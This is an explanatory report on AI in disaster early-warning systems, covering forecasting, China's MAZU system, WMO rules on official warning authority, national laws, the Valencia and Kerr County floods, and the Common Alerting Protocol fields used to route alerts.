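# AI in disaster early warning: judging sources, communicating uncertainty and routing alerts through public authorities

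## What is an early-warning system, and what does AI do in one?

An early-warning system includes every step from identifying where a hazard can strike, to detecting it, to warning people and helping them act. These systems cover floods, storms, wildfires, earthquakes, tsunamis, heat and drought. Warning time ranges from seconds before an earthquake's shaking arrives to months as a drought develops. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used at every stage, but researchers and weather services have applied it far more to mapping risks and forecasting than to reaching the public.

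The United Nations divides an early-warning system into four pillars: risk knowledge, detection and forecasting, communication, and preparedness. Warning people about a river flood involves all four.

Planners build risk knowledge years before a flood by mapping which streets lie on the flood plain, how deep the water stood in earlier floods, and who lives there and could not leave without help. Detection begins with rain gauges, radar and river gauges upstream. A flood model then uses recorded and forecast rain to predict the river level at the town some hours ahead. Communication starts when the predicted level approaches the top of the banks. An official decides whether to warn, chooses the words and the area, and sends the message. Preparedness matters because people need to know which road stays dry and where they can sleep if the message is to help them.

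In the early hours of 23 May 2024, this chain ended with a severe flood warning for two hamlets on the River Roe, south of Carlisle in England. The warning came with an Emergency Alert, a message that can reach anyone with a mobile phone in a chosen area when there is a risk to life, according to the Environment Agency's *Advances in flood forecasting* (2024).

Nepal had monsoon flood warning systems too, and in August 2026 they failed. A glacier collapsed and sent rock, ice and water down a valley so fast that the torrent swept many people away before they could transmit the data that would have triggered warnings, according to The Standard's *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks*. More than 1,000 people died, by the UN figures in ABC Color's *La mortalidad en los países con sistemas de alerta temprana por desastres* (2026). Phone calls from further up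 the valley saved some people, and one headmaster evacuated 900 pupils without an official alert.

In 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched Early Warnings for All, an initiative that aims to protect every person on Earth with an early-warning system by the end of 2027. Four bodies each lead one part, according to the *Report on activities related to Climate Change Monitoring & Adaptation* (2026) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU): the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) leads on risk knowledge, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) on forecasting, ITU on communication, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation (IFRC) on preparedness.

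By November 2026, 136 countries, or 70% of all countries, reported having a system that covers several hazards. UNDRR and WMO found that disaster mortality was 6.1 times lower in countries with the stronger systems, according to allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives*. The ratio probably overstates what warnings achieve alone, since countries that can afford good systems can usually afford better roads and hospitals too. The Standard reported that only 64 countries had capability in all four parts, and that the head of UNDRR thought the 2027 target was unlikely to be met. In poorer countries, fewer than half of the people who received a warning were able to act on it.

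### The basic terms

Forecasters commonly grade their messages. A watch means that a hazard may develop, while a warning means that people should act because the hazard is expected or already happening. *Transforming the flood service* (2020), a British government blog post, lists England's three grades for floods as flood alert, flood warning and severe flood warning. A flood alert is roughly equivalent to a watch.

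Lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the hazard. If high water takes six hours to travel from an upstream gauge to the town, and officials spend two of those hours checking and deciding, the lead time is four hours. Better forecasting, quicker drafting and quicker approval all lengthen it.

A warning system can raise false alarms or miss events. Suppose a town receives 20 flood warnings in a decade and the river floods after eight of them. The other 12 are false alarms, so the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by an event, is 12/20, or 60%. If the river also floods twice without a warning, the system has missed two of ten floods. Officials can reduce misses by issuing warnings at lower river levels, but this causes more false alarms.

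A single forecast gives one river level but doesn't show how wrong it might be. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points or models, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the results differ. If 15 of 50 runs predict water over the flood wall by midnight on Thursday, the simplest estimate of the hazard probability is 30%. A hazard probability needs a stated event, place and period so that people can check it afterwards.

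The number of forecasts in an ensemble matters most for rare outcomes. Google says it increased its cyclone model's ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000 within a year (PreventionWeb, *WeatherNext AI model achieves breakthrough forecasting cyclones*). If an outcome has a true chance of 1 in 200, there is a 78% chance that none of 50 independent forecasts will include it (0.995 to the power of 50). With 1,000 forecasts, that chance falls below 1%.

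Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a service gives a 30% chance of flooding, the river should flood on about 30 of every 100 such occasions. Extra model runs do not correct a fault they all share, so runs that start from the same bad rainfall estimate can agree closely and all be wrong. It therefore helps to keep the hazard probability separate from source confidence, which is how much the sensors, models or reports behind an estimate can be trusted. A jammed river gauge can produce a 90% flood probability that deserves very little trust. According to *Transforming the flood service*, members of the public in England can report a faulty gauge, and staff pass the query to the flood warning duty officers.

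### Where AI does the work

Most research on AI in early warning concerns the early stages, risk knowledge and forecasting. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 324 papers and found 55% relevant to risk knowledge, 38% to forecasting, 6% to communication and 1% to preparedness. About 79% of the case studies were research only, and the other 21% were prototypes or working systems. Practice has advanced unevenly since many of those papers appeared.

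AI's most established operational use is in forecasting. A traditional weather model solves equations for the physics of the atmosphere, which takes a very large computer. An AI weather model learns from decades of past observations and model output how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next, and once trained it often needs much less computing power. According to WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the national weather services of Germany, Canada and the United States run such models operationally. For rivers, researchers often choose a type of neural network that retains information over long periods, so that weeks of earlier rain and the wetness of the soil affect today's estimate. Many systems for nowcasting (forecasting the next minutes or hours) are still being tested or piloted.

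AI models are limited by their data. WMO cautions that they may do worse during rare events and in places with few observations. A disaster in a poor country often meets both conditions. Tiggeloven and colleagues note that Africa has 37 weather radar stations, compared with 636 in Europe and the United States.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is the best-known case of official forecasters using an AI forecast. Google says its model predicted the landfall five days ahead and that the US National Hurricane Center used it. ITU's *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*, which presents a report that ITU, UNDRR, WMO and IFRC launched in July 2026, says less about the Center's use, stating that it "examined" experimental guidance of this kind alongside conventional models. It adds that a large portion of Google's ensemble showed the storm reaching Category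 5, the top of the scale. In both accounts, the AI forecast went to professional forecasters, and Jamaica's weather service informed the public.

AI tools that detect hazards are also commercially available. ITU's *AI Solutions Catalogue for Early Warning Systems* grades tools by readiness. Those it lists as operational include a network of solar-powered gas sensors that detect wildfires within minutes.

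Estimating impact means predicting what the weather will do to the people and buildings in its path. That requires a record of where they are, which AI is useful for compiling. In Tonga, according to UN-SPIDER (2026), a UN space programme for disaster management, software extracts building outlines from satellite images with 30-centimetre detail and simulates a flood among them so that officials can compare evacuation routes. In Liberia, ITU and its partners combined AI population estimates with mobile coverage and flood maps to find people at risk whom a phone alert would not reach. ITU's catalogue still lists the coverage tool as a pilot. Forecasts can also trigger aid directly. According to Google, the UN's humanitarian office begins a set of early measures in Nigeria's Adamawa state when the company's river forecasts indicate a high risk of significant flooding.

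There is less evidence about AI in the later stages of the warning chain. Intersec (2026), which sells public-warning software, claims that duty officers in England use its own AI assistant to draft flood warnings in seconds instead of minutes, always with human oversight. ITU's catalogue lists a generator of warning text for emergency authorities as a pilot, a system that translates alerts into indigenous languages as a proof of concept, and a tool that turns emergency information into sign language as operational. England's Environment Agency also has a virtual assistant, "Hello EA", that answers questions about flooding, which it introduced first in Devon and Cornwall. According to the Digital Planning Directory, the assistant is meant to improve awareness and preparation, for example by persuading people to sign up for flood warnings, which is easier than telling a household whether to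 evacuate.

AI models extend lead times for tropical cyclones and flash floods by an average of 30 minutes, according to ITU's *Opening Remarks, AI for Early Warnings for All* (2026), the speech that launched the July report. This average is hard to interpret because it doesn't show the gain for flash floods separately. Half an hour may decide who survives a flash flood, but it means little for a cyclone that forecasters have followed for days.

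### MAZU: one system for the whole chain

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human direction between them. China's MAZU (Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal) is the most prominent attempt to use one in early warning. The China Meteorological Administration launched MAZU in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, according to WMO's *AI-powered meteorology supports Early Warnings for All* (2025). It is a package of satellite data, forecasting models and warning tools on a cloud platform, which Chinese engineers adapt to each country. It includes the Shanghai Meteorological Service's MAZU-Urban, an agent for cities.

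As ITU describes it, MAZU covers all four parts of the chain: risk databases, monitoring and forecast tools, AI-generated reports on disaster conditions, and emergency guidelines for people in different roles. It comes as an all-in-one machine for professional departments such as weather offices, a tablet for ports and shipping, and a mobile app that gives the public location-based alerts and evacuation guidance. *中国の気象AI「MAZU（媽祖）」の航海記*, from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, quotes a Mongolian forecaster who describes feeding in satellite snow data and designing prompts so that the system writes evacuation guidance in the local language. In Djibouti, a version for the Doraleh port can send warnings directly to frontline workers, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026).

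Nearly everything known about how widely MAZU is used comes from its makers, the Chinese government or Chinese state media, and their wording shifts. The safest reading is that there are a handful of working installations and a few dozen trials. Accounts from April 2026 onwards put customised versions in seven countries: Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Jordan, Sri Lanka, Mongolia and Djibouti. Beyond those, *China expands MAZU early warning system to boost global climate cooperation* (China SCIO, 2026), a government press release, says more than 40 national weather agencies are "using" MAZU services through the cloud, while the Shanghai Municipal Government says more than 40 countries "tested" them. In March 2026 an official of the China Meteorological Administration told People's Daily that 43 countries and regions were in online trial operation and that five of the seven countries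 above, all but Jordan and Sri Lanka, were running the system locally in real time. The wording about MAZU-Urban has changed in a similar way. Gong (2025), in *China's Climate Early Warning AI System*, wrote that it "has been piloted" in 35 countries and regions, and a year later the Shanghai government called it "now used" in the same number.

Claims about performance need the same care. In China Daily's *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'*, a Shanghai official says that the city's AI models have increased the average lead time for severe convective weather (violent local storms) to over four hours. A lead time means little without the false alarms and misses that go with it, because a service could achieve a long lead time by issuing warnings every day. *China Unveils AI System to Sharpen Global Weather Warnings* (2026), from Shanghai's City News Service, credits MAZU with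 an accurate forecast of a Mongolian sandstorm in April 2026, but one success doesn't show how reliable the system is. The same outlet describes a model for Nigeria that computes daily flood hazards along nearly 20,000 river channels in five seconds. That figure measures speed rather than accuracy, and the Nigerian work was still a pilot in June 2026, according to ECNS's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026).

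ECNS, also state media, lists "real-time automated weather alert broadcasting" among the agent's functions. This could mean that software distributes warnings a forecaster has already approved, or that the agent itself decides to issue them. City News Service says the upgrade for Djibouti, due in service by the end of 2026, has "one-click alerting", which suggests that a person triggers each alert.

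### What the UN agencies recommend

The July 2026 report uses MAZU as its example of an end-to-end system, but its general position is cautious. The summary in UNDRR's *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems* calls AI an "enabling technology" that still depends on strong institutions and human expertise. The four agencies make six recommendations. Countries should build the ground stations, sensors and satellite links that AI models depend on, above all in small island states and the least developed countries. They should govern AI through national focal points, clear accountability and human oversight of life-safety decisions. Designers should work with the communities at risk and make tools that function in several languages and on weak connections. Systems should connect the four parts from the start, so that data from one improves the others. Funders should pay for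 the step from pilot to full operation, and AI should be used where existing systems have gaps.

Of the recommendations, human oversight has the most consequences for warnings, but it could mean either that an official approves every message before it goes out or that an official approves in advance the rules by which a machine sends messages. Approving each message delays a warning by a few minutes, which is a small part of the lead time for a river that will peak tomorrow but can be all of it for an earthquake. Android phones already deliver earthquake alerts that no official approves individually. WMO is firmer about responsibility, stating that human experts remain responsible for evaluating AI output and interpreting its uncertainty, and that national weather services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings.

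The duty officer in the town by the river sees a 30% chance of flooding by Thursday midnight, forecast by an AI model trained on few floods of this size. How far should the officer trust the model and the gauges behind that figure? How can a warning tell households that the forecast is uncertain and still make clear what to do? Who is entitled to send the warning?

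## Who has the authority to warn the public, and why?

The national weather service, or a flood agency chosen by the government, usually has the authority to issue weather and flood warnings. Ordering an evacuation is a separate power that often belongs to a mayor, a governor or the police. Meteorologists defend this arrangement with the principle of the single official voice, which is that public warnings should come from one recognised authority so that people do not receive conflicting ones. AI makes this principle more important because a technology company can now forecast a flood in a country where it has no office and send the forecast straight to people's phones.

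A country can follow the principle of a single official voice while naming different bodies for floods, earthquakes and wildfires, as long as the public hears one official warning about each event.

### How WMO wrote the principle into its rules

WMO's members are states and territories, and most send the head of their weather service as their representative. In June 2025 the organisation invited Google, Microsoft, AccuWeather and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science to discuss AI forecasting. The companies promised to work with weather services rather than compete with them, according to WMO (2025), and the participants agreed that firms could help by passing official warnings on to their own customers. They also noted that a developer could build one AI system that forecasts a hazard and then decides what to do about it, which "may conflict with the Single Authoritative Voice principle".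 They left this conflict for later discussion.

The same week, WMO's Executive Council, which governs between the full congresses, adopted an AI action plan that upholds weather services as the "single authoritative voice" on warnings (WMO, 2025). In July the secretariat sent members a draft appeal urging companies and universities to respect each member's "sovereign right" to organise weather services under its own laws, including those on early warnings (WMO, *Input to the draft Congress statement*, 2025).

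An Extraordinary Congress of all the members met that October and made two decisions relevant to who may warn the public. One was to adopt the appeal, now titled the WMO Call. The July draft had described a weather service as "the authoritative voice of the country", but WMO (2025) used the stronger phrase "single official and authoritative voice" when announcing the final text. The Call is a non-binding invitation to cooperate.

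Congress's other decision, which has more force, added a Section 6 on early warning services to WMO's Technical Regulations. The aim stated in WMO's agenda for the meeting was to set minimum requirements for members to warn "as the single official and authoritative voice" without unnecessary conflict with their national laws. According to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings* (2025), the regulations should also help get the role of weather services written into national legislation.

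In July 2026 the Secretary-General of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), Celeste Saulo, told members that the new section of its technical regulations on early warning services was available in all the organisation's languages (Saulo (2026), in *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress*). A second letter, WMO (2026), explained that members "shall" establish and operate early warning services, designate "official provider(s)" with clearly defined responsibilities, and make sure that warnings go out. In WMO's regulations, "shall" marks an obligation. The section recommends but does not require the Common Alerting Protocol, the international data format for alerts.

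These rules are narrower than the slogan. They cover weather, water, climate and related environmental hazards, so they exclude earthquakes. The plural in "provider(s)" allows several official bodies. Most importantly, the duties fall on governments, which must name the official warners. As the letter describes it, Section 6 doesn't require a government to stop anyone else from warning, and WMO has no power over a company that issues its own warnings. National law determines whether an AI developer may send its own flood warnings.

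WMO's statements on AI since the Congress repeat the position without adding to it. Véronique Bouchet, a senior director, restated it at a workshop in Brussels in December 2025, according to WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026). In July 2026, Saulo said that AI should enhance the public mission of weather services, "not bypass it" (WMO's *AI in Disaster Resilience* (2026)). The Executive Council met again in June 2026, and Saulo's summary of its decisions in *Outcomes of the eightieth session of the WMO Executive Council (EC-80)* (2026) includes none on AI.

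### The register of alerting authorities

Phone network and weather app operators that receive a flood alert need to know whether the sender was authorised to issue it. WMO and ITU set up the international Register of Alerting Authorities for this purpose. Each country's permanent representative to WMO maintains its entries. According to WMO, the representative should list every alerting authority the country recognises, which can include fire services and civil protection agencies as well as the weather service. Each authority receives a unique number, beginning 2.49.0, and includes it in its alerts. In August 2026 WMO asked members to nominate editors and update their entries.

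WMO doesn't vet the names in the register, whose home page describes them as alerting authorities "as identified by Members" (WMO). The OID Repository, a directory of identifiers of this kind, records a discussion of the policy at a 2014 workshop in Negombo, Sri Lanka. Participants asked about organisations such as motorway control centres, airports, power stations and chemical plants, which aren't authorised to warn the public but do alert the bodies that are. WMO answered that it doesn't restrict which authorities a country designates, or whether they send their alerts publicly or privately.

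That answer suits AI detection rather well. A government could recognise the operator of a wildfire camera network and give it an identification number for alerts that go only to the fire service. The fire service could then trace each alert to a known source, and the operator would gain no right to address the public.

Companies that republish official alerts have a different status. ITU calls them alert hubs and gives AccuWeather, Google Public Alerts and Windy.com as examples. A hub gathers alerts and shows copies to its own audience, but it isn't an alerting authority. A chatbot that repeats a flood warning word for word is doing the same job as a hub, but one that writes its own warning from river data has taken on the authority's job, and the three legal systems below would treat it very differently.

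### Japan: nobody else may warn

Japan has the strictest law of the three. Article 23 of the *Meteorological Service Act* (1952; Japanese Law Translation, 2026 version) bars anyone other than the Japan Meteorological Agency from issuing warnings of weather, earthquakes, volcanic activity, tsunamis, storm surges, high waves or floods. A Cabinet Order makes a few exceptions, including one that lets a mayor issue a tsunami warning if the municipality cannot receive the Agency's warnings in time.

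The ban's scope depends on the Act's definitions of a forecast, which is an announced prediction based on observations, and a warning, which is a forecast made to warn that a serious disaster may occur. On a plain reading, the ban doesn't cover someone who reports that a street is already flooded, because that is an observation, but it does cover someone who tells people on the next street that theirs will flood within the hour.

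Private forecasting is legal with a licence from the Agency. An AI flood service would have to predict floods by a method that meets the government's technical standards. If it also predicts the weather behind the flood, it must have a certified weather forecaster handle those predictions at each office that makes them. It may supply flood forecasts only to customers who have first been told what to watch for when using them, and must take steps to keep the forecasts from everyone else. A chatbot that gave its own flood forecasts to anyone who asked would be very unlikely to meet this condition. The service must also be able to receive the Agency's own warnings quickly and try to pass them on to its users.

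Japan's rules for foreign companies that issue forecasts became clearer on 29 May 2026, the date given in the Japan Meteorological Agency's *「気象業務法及び水防法の一部を改正する法律の施行期日を定める政令案」及び「気象業務法施行令の一部を改正する政令案」を閣議決定* (2026). These companies need a licence if they clearly intend to serve people in Japan, and they must name a representative or agent there. The Agency's *外国法人等が予報業務を行う場合における気象業務法の適用に関する考え方* (2026) lists signs of this intent, including offering forecasts in Japanese, taking payment in yen, distributing an app through a Japanese app store, building forecasts into phones sold in the country, and showing the Agency's official warnings next to the company's own forecasts. The Agency can publish the names of those who break the law.

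Along with its monopoly, the Agency has a duty to immediately notify bodies that include the police, the prefectures and NHK, the public broadcaster, when it issues a warning. NHK must broadcast the warning at once. Mayors must make efforts to tell residents, but for an emergency warning, the highest grade, the Act requires them to tell residents immediately.

### The United States: protected channels and signals

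American law, by contrast, allows private companies to publish their own weather warnings, and AccuWeather has built a business on doing so. The law does restrict access to the official channels and the use of official signals.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the main channel, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System. It sends messages to mobile phones as Wireless Emergency Alerts and to radio and television through the Emergency Alert System. Well over a thousand public bodies can use it, including the National Weather Service, states, counties and tribal governments. To join, a local body must sign an agreement with FEMA, train its staff, get a digital certificate that identifies it to the system, and have a state official review its request to alert the public. A private AI company cannot join on its own.

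Federal rules forbid transmitting the Emergency Alert System's codes or attention tones, or a recording or imitation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or an approved public service announcement. A similar rule covers the phone alert signal. The Federal Communications Commission enforces these rules even when nobody meant to deceive. It fined Viacom, ESPN and NBCUniversal about $1.9 million in total for showing an advertisement for the film *Olympus Has Fallen* that contained the tones. It is a separate crime to knowingly publish a counterfeit forecast or warning and present it as the government's.

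An AI company in the United States may tell its users that it expects their street to flood tonight, but it may not use the official alert tones to wake them or claim that the message comes from the National Weather Service.

### The European Union: a duty to carry warnings, and a gap in the AI Act

Under the EU treaties, member states are responsible for civil protection, and the Union only supports and coordinates their work. Each country decides who may send public warnings, so the main EU rule on them, Article 110 of the European Electronic Communications Code, concerns their delivery. Since June 2022, where a country has a public warning system, mobile operators must send its warnings to people in the affected area. A country may instead use an app or another method if it reaches people as effectively, including visitors. In Germany, the law gives the national weather service the task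 of issuing official warnings, and commercial forecasters also publish their own.

The EU's European Flood Awareness System forecasts floods for the whole continent but defers to national authorities on warning the public. It sends its notifications to the national and regional services that have joined it, and doesn't show its live forecasts to the public.

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, does not include public warning. It does include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, and AI that dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances or sets priorities among them. It also includes AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A flood model that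 helps run a drinking-water reservoir might qualify as a safety component, but a model that only forecasts floods for a warning centre would not.

Software that ranks emergency calls from a flooded town must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Oddly, these requirements do not apply to software that advises whether to warn the town, though an error there could lead to more deaths. The European Commission can add to the list of uses that the requirements cover.

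The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the requirements for Annex III systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027.

Article 50, however, does cover warnings. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An AI-drafted flood warning therefore needs no label if an official checks it and the agency takes responsibility for it, but it does need one if the software sends it unreviewed.

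### The case for one voice

Defenders of the principle most often mention the danger of conflicting instructions. If the flood agency tells people on the east bank to go upstairs while an app with a different model tells them to drive out, some will take roads that are about to flood, and others will lose time working out which message to believe. This is a reason to have one set of instructions, but not to limit it to one channel. People often look for confirmation before they act, so hearing the same advice from a phone, a radio and a neighbour strengthens a warning, and WMO accepts that companies can help in this way.

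Local knowledge can be hard for an outside system to acquire. A developer can buy elevation maps and satellite images of any town, but the duty officer may also know that a culvert has been blocked since last week and that a festival has filled the campsite by the river.

Another reason to give public authorities control of warnings is that they also control the response. An evacuation needs open shelters, buses, and police at the junctions. A warning that arrives before any of these are ready can put thousands of people on the road with nowhere to go, and only the authorities can time the message to fit the preparations. This argument is strong for a hurricane two days away but weak for a flash flood, where the right advice is to climb to higher ground at once.

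Finally, whoever warns the public must be accountable for mistakes. Voters can remove a minister, an inquiry can question an agency, and courts can try officials, as Italian courts did over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A foreign company whose terms of use disclaim liability is harder to hold to account. But fear of blame can also make officials hesitate, and a company with less to lose may warn the public sooner.

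WMO has a stake in this question because the principle protects the role of its members' weather services. In its account of the June 2025 meeting, it insists that AI must not "undermine their mandate". Saulo told the July 2026 summit that people trust official warnings because they come from accountable public institutions, but she offered no evidence that they do. The companies also have interests, since they train their models on observations that public services collect. None of this refutes the arguments, but it is a reason to test them against cases in which official warnings came late.

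### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Three public bodies shared the work of warning the Spanish province of Valencia. The state weather agency, AEMET, forecast the rain. The Júcar river basin authority, also a state body, measured the rivers. The regional government ran the emergency centre and decided whether to send an ES-Alert, the message that reaches every compatible phone in a chosen area.

| Time | What happened |
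|---|---|
| 28 October, evening | The University of Valencia cancels the next day's classes because of the forecast. |
| About 07:30 | AEMET raises its warning for part of the province to red, the highest level. |
| About 12:20 | The regional emergency centre alerts municipalities to rising water in the Poyo, a normally dry ravine that runs through the suburbs south of the city. |
| About 13:00 | The regional president, Carlos Mazón, says publicly that he expects the storm to weaken by about 18:00. AEMET's red warning stays in force. |
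| About 16:15 | The river authority reports by e-mail that the flow in the Poyo has fallen to about 29 cubic metres a second. |
| 17:00 | The crisis committee of regional and state officials meets. Much of its attention goes to the Forata dam, on another river. |
| 18:43 | The river authority's next e-mail on the Poyo gives a flow of 1,686 cubic metres a second, nearly 60 times as much. |
| About 18:55 | The gauge records about 2,280 cubic metres a second, and then the flood destroys it. |
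| 20:11 | The regional government sends the first ES-Alert. |

The floods killed about 230 people in the province. When the alert reached people's phones, water had been running through Paiporta and neighbouring towns for more than an hour, and many of the victims were already dead. The message told people to avoid travel anywhere in the province, but it didn't mention the ravine or tell people to leave garages and ground floors and go upstairs.

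Regional leaders have blamed the river authority for sending no e-mail for two and a half hours. The authority's defenders reply that its gauge readings were available online throughout and that the decision to alert belonged to the region. Both points can be true, but the alert went out 88 minutes after the 18:43 e-mail reached the emergency centre and more than twelve hours after the red warning was issued.

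The case weakens the simple argument about conflicting messages, because officials contradicted each other. People following the news at lunchtime could hear that the weather agency had issued a red warning and that Mazón, the head of the regional government, expected conditions to improve. The case supports the argument about accountability somewhat better. A judge in Catarroja, one of the flooded towns, opened a criminal investigation into how regional officials had handled the emergency, and Mazón announced his resignation in November 2025, a year after the floods.

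### Kerr County, Texas, 4 July 2025

Kerr County lies in the hills west of San Antonio, and summer camps line the upper Guadalupe River there. Two official bodies, the National Weather Service and the county, could send alerts to every compatible phone in the area. The county also used CodeRED, a commercial service that calls and texts people who have signed up.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
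| 3 July, 13:18 | The National Weather Service issues a flood watch that includes Kerr County. |
| 4 July, 01:14 | It issues a flash flood warning for part of the county, which triggers a Wireless Emergency Alert on phones. |
| 04:03 | It declares a flash flood emergency, its gravest level, and phones receive another alert. |
| 04:22 | A firefighter near the river asks the sheriff's dispatcher to send a CodeRED message telling residents of Hunt to find higher ground. The dispatcher replies that a supervisor has to approve it. |
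| About 05:00 | Some residents receive a CodeRED message. Others say that theirs came after 10:00. |
| 05:34 | The Weather Service extends the flash flood emergency down the river towards Kerrville, the county seat. |

More than 115 people died in the county, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic. Texas officials said the river rose about 26 feet (8 metres) in 45 minutes. The county sent no Wireless Emergency Alert of its own that morning. Its emergency management coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep during the critical hours.

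The first official phone alert came about three hours before the river's most destructive rise at Hunt, when most people were asleep. It covered a wide area in a region where flash flood warnings are common, and it could not reach valleys with poor mobile coverage or children whose camp did not allow phones. There was still no local message naming the river and telling people to get away from it immediately. A firefighter who could see the water asked for one but had to wait for approval.

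### More warners, or a faster official route?

An additional forecast from an AI flood app would have added little in Kerr County, because the notification would have gone to the same sleeping people, over the same patchy network, after a federal agency had already warned them. Sirens along the river would have reached people without phones. The county had tried and failed to get funding for a flood warning system years earlier. After the disaster, Texas passed a law to bring sirens to flood-prone areas. Letting the dispatcher send a message that the county had written and approved in advance would have alerted subscribed residents at least half an hour sooner.

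An independent warning service might have done more in Valencia. The gauge readings were online, so software could have spotted the rise in the Poyo before the 18:43 e-mail and notified its users. But an app reaches only the people who have installed it, whereas an ES-Alert reaches nearly everyone in the area. An instruction to evacuate could also have sent more people to fetch their cars from underground garages, where some of the victims drowned, so the service's operators would have needed to know these towns well enough to tell people to go upstairs.

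A faster official route would have reached people widely as well as quickly. Months earlier, the region could have agreed with the river authority on a flow in the Poyo that would trigger an alert, defined the area to be warned and written the message. The authority's duty staff, or an automatic rule, could then have sent it without waiting for a committee. The public would still have received warnings from a single official source, but more than one body could have triggered them. WMO argues that reliability, accountability and public trust must match speed in warnings that protect life. A rule approved in calm conditions can meet that test better than a decision improvised in a meeting during the emergency.

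All this assumes an authority with gauges, staff and a way to reach phones. Spain and Texas had these, but many countries do not. Down To Earth's *'No one should die for lack of warning'* reports that in assessments of 62 countries, half had only basic capacity to monitor hazards and another 16% had less. A warning from a foreign company's model may be the only one people there get. With no official warning for it to contradict, reserving warnings for the authorities would not protect people from conflicting messages.

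## How does a machine's finding become an official alert?

Suppose the town by the river lies in an American county. At 2 a.m. on a Thursday, the county's flood model predicts water over the flood wall by 6 a.m. in 36 of its 50 runs, a probability of 72%. Before phones can wake the town's residents, the finding has to reach an official who can judge it and approve a message and the area it will cover. The message then has to pass through a federal gateway to the mobile networks. The town and the times are fictional, but the message format and the American rules are real.

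### What the duty officer sees

A figure of 72% alone would be a poor reason to wake a town. The report needs to give an official enough evidence to check the finding quickly: which gauges and rainfall data the model used, when each last reported, whether a second gauge or the radar agrees, which streets would flood, and how many people sleep there.

It also needs a deadline. If the water arrives at 06:00, the evacuation takes two and a half hours, and writing and delivering the alert takes 15 minutes, a decision after 03:15 comes too late for some residents.

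The duty officer opens the report at 02:06. She looks at the bridge camera, finds that a second gauge is rising at the same rate, and telephones the National Weather Service, where a forecaster sees heavy rain upstream on the radar. She adds the campsite to the model's map, which left it out because the population data cover only buildings. At 02:24 a second officer reads the alert text, checks the map and signs off. The alert goes out a minute later.

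Both the model's report and the public alert can use the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a standard from the industry consortium OASIS. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) allows for sensor systems that report to analysis centres as well as officials who warn the public. Here are the main fields for the two messages.

| CAP field | Model's report to the duty officer | County's alert to the public |
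|---|---|---|
| Identifier | AFM-0417 | ACEM-0093 |
| Sender | alder-flood-model | alder-county-em |
| Sent | Thursday 02:04, with time zone | Thursday 02:25, with time zone |
| Status | Actual | Actual |
| Message type | Alert | Alert |
| Scope | Private | Public |
| Addresses | Duty officer | (empty) |
| Category | Met (includes floods) | Met |
| Event | River over flood wall | River flood |
| Response type | Assess | Evacuate |
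| Urgency | Immediate | Immediate |
| Severity | Extreme | Extreme |
| Certainty | Likely | Likely |
| Expires | 03:15 | 08:00 |
| Area | Outline of the streets behind the wall | The same streets and the campsite |
| Instruction | Check the evidence and decide by 03:15 | Leave now for the high school |
| Extra parameters | Probability 72%; two gauges agree | (empty) |

The code "Assess" means that the recipient should evaluate the information. The standard advises against using it in public warnings, but it suits a machine's report well. Under an early specification for the American gateway, Cover Pages' *CAP v1.1 IPAWS Public Review Profile*, the phone-alert system rejects any message that has that code, a list of addresses or a scope other than Public. Under those rules, it would reject the model's report for all three reasons if somebody sent it to the gateway by mistake.

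### Urgency, severity and certainty

Three of the fields grade the danger, and the standard defines every grade.

| Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: people should act immediately | Extreme: extraordinary threat to life or property | Observed: the event has happened or is under way |
| Expected: people should act soon, within the next hour | Severe: significant threat | Likely: probability above about 50% |
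| Future: people should act in the near future | Moderate: possible threat | Possible: probability of about 50% or less |
| Past: people no longer need to act | Minor: minimal or no known threat | Unlikely: probability near zero |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Urgency depends on when people must act. The flood is more than three hours away when the alert goes out, but the evacuation takes most of that time, so the officer correctly chooses Immediate.

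The certainty scale is crude. "Likely" covers both 51% and 99%, and "Possible" covers everything from a few per cent up to an even chance. The scale also fails to separate the probability of the hazard from confidence in the source. OASIS's introduction to the format describes certainty as confidence in the observation or prediction, while its list of codes defines the grades by the probability of the event. A 72% forecast would be coded "Likely" whether it came from a jammed gauge or four good ones. The county can add parameters for the exact probability and the state of the gauges, but software elsewhere will ignore parameters it doesn't recognise.

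### From the gateway to the phones

The county's alert goes to FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which checks it and passes it to the mobile networks. Most networks then use cell broadcast, in which a cell tower transmits one message to every phone in range instead of texting each number, so having many recipients doesn't slow it down.

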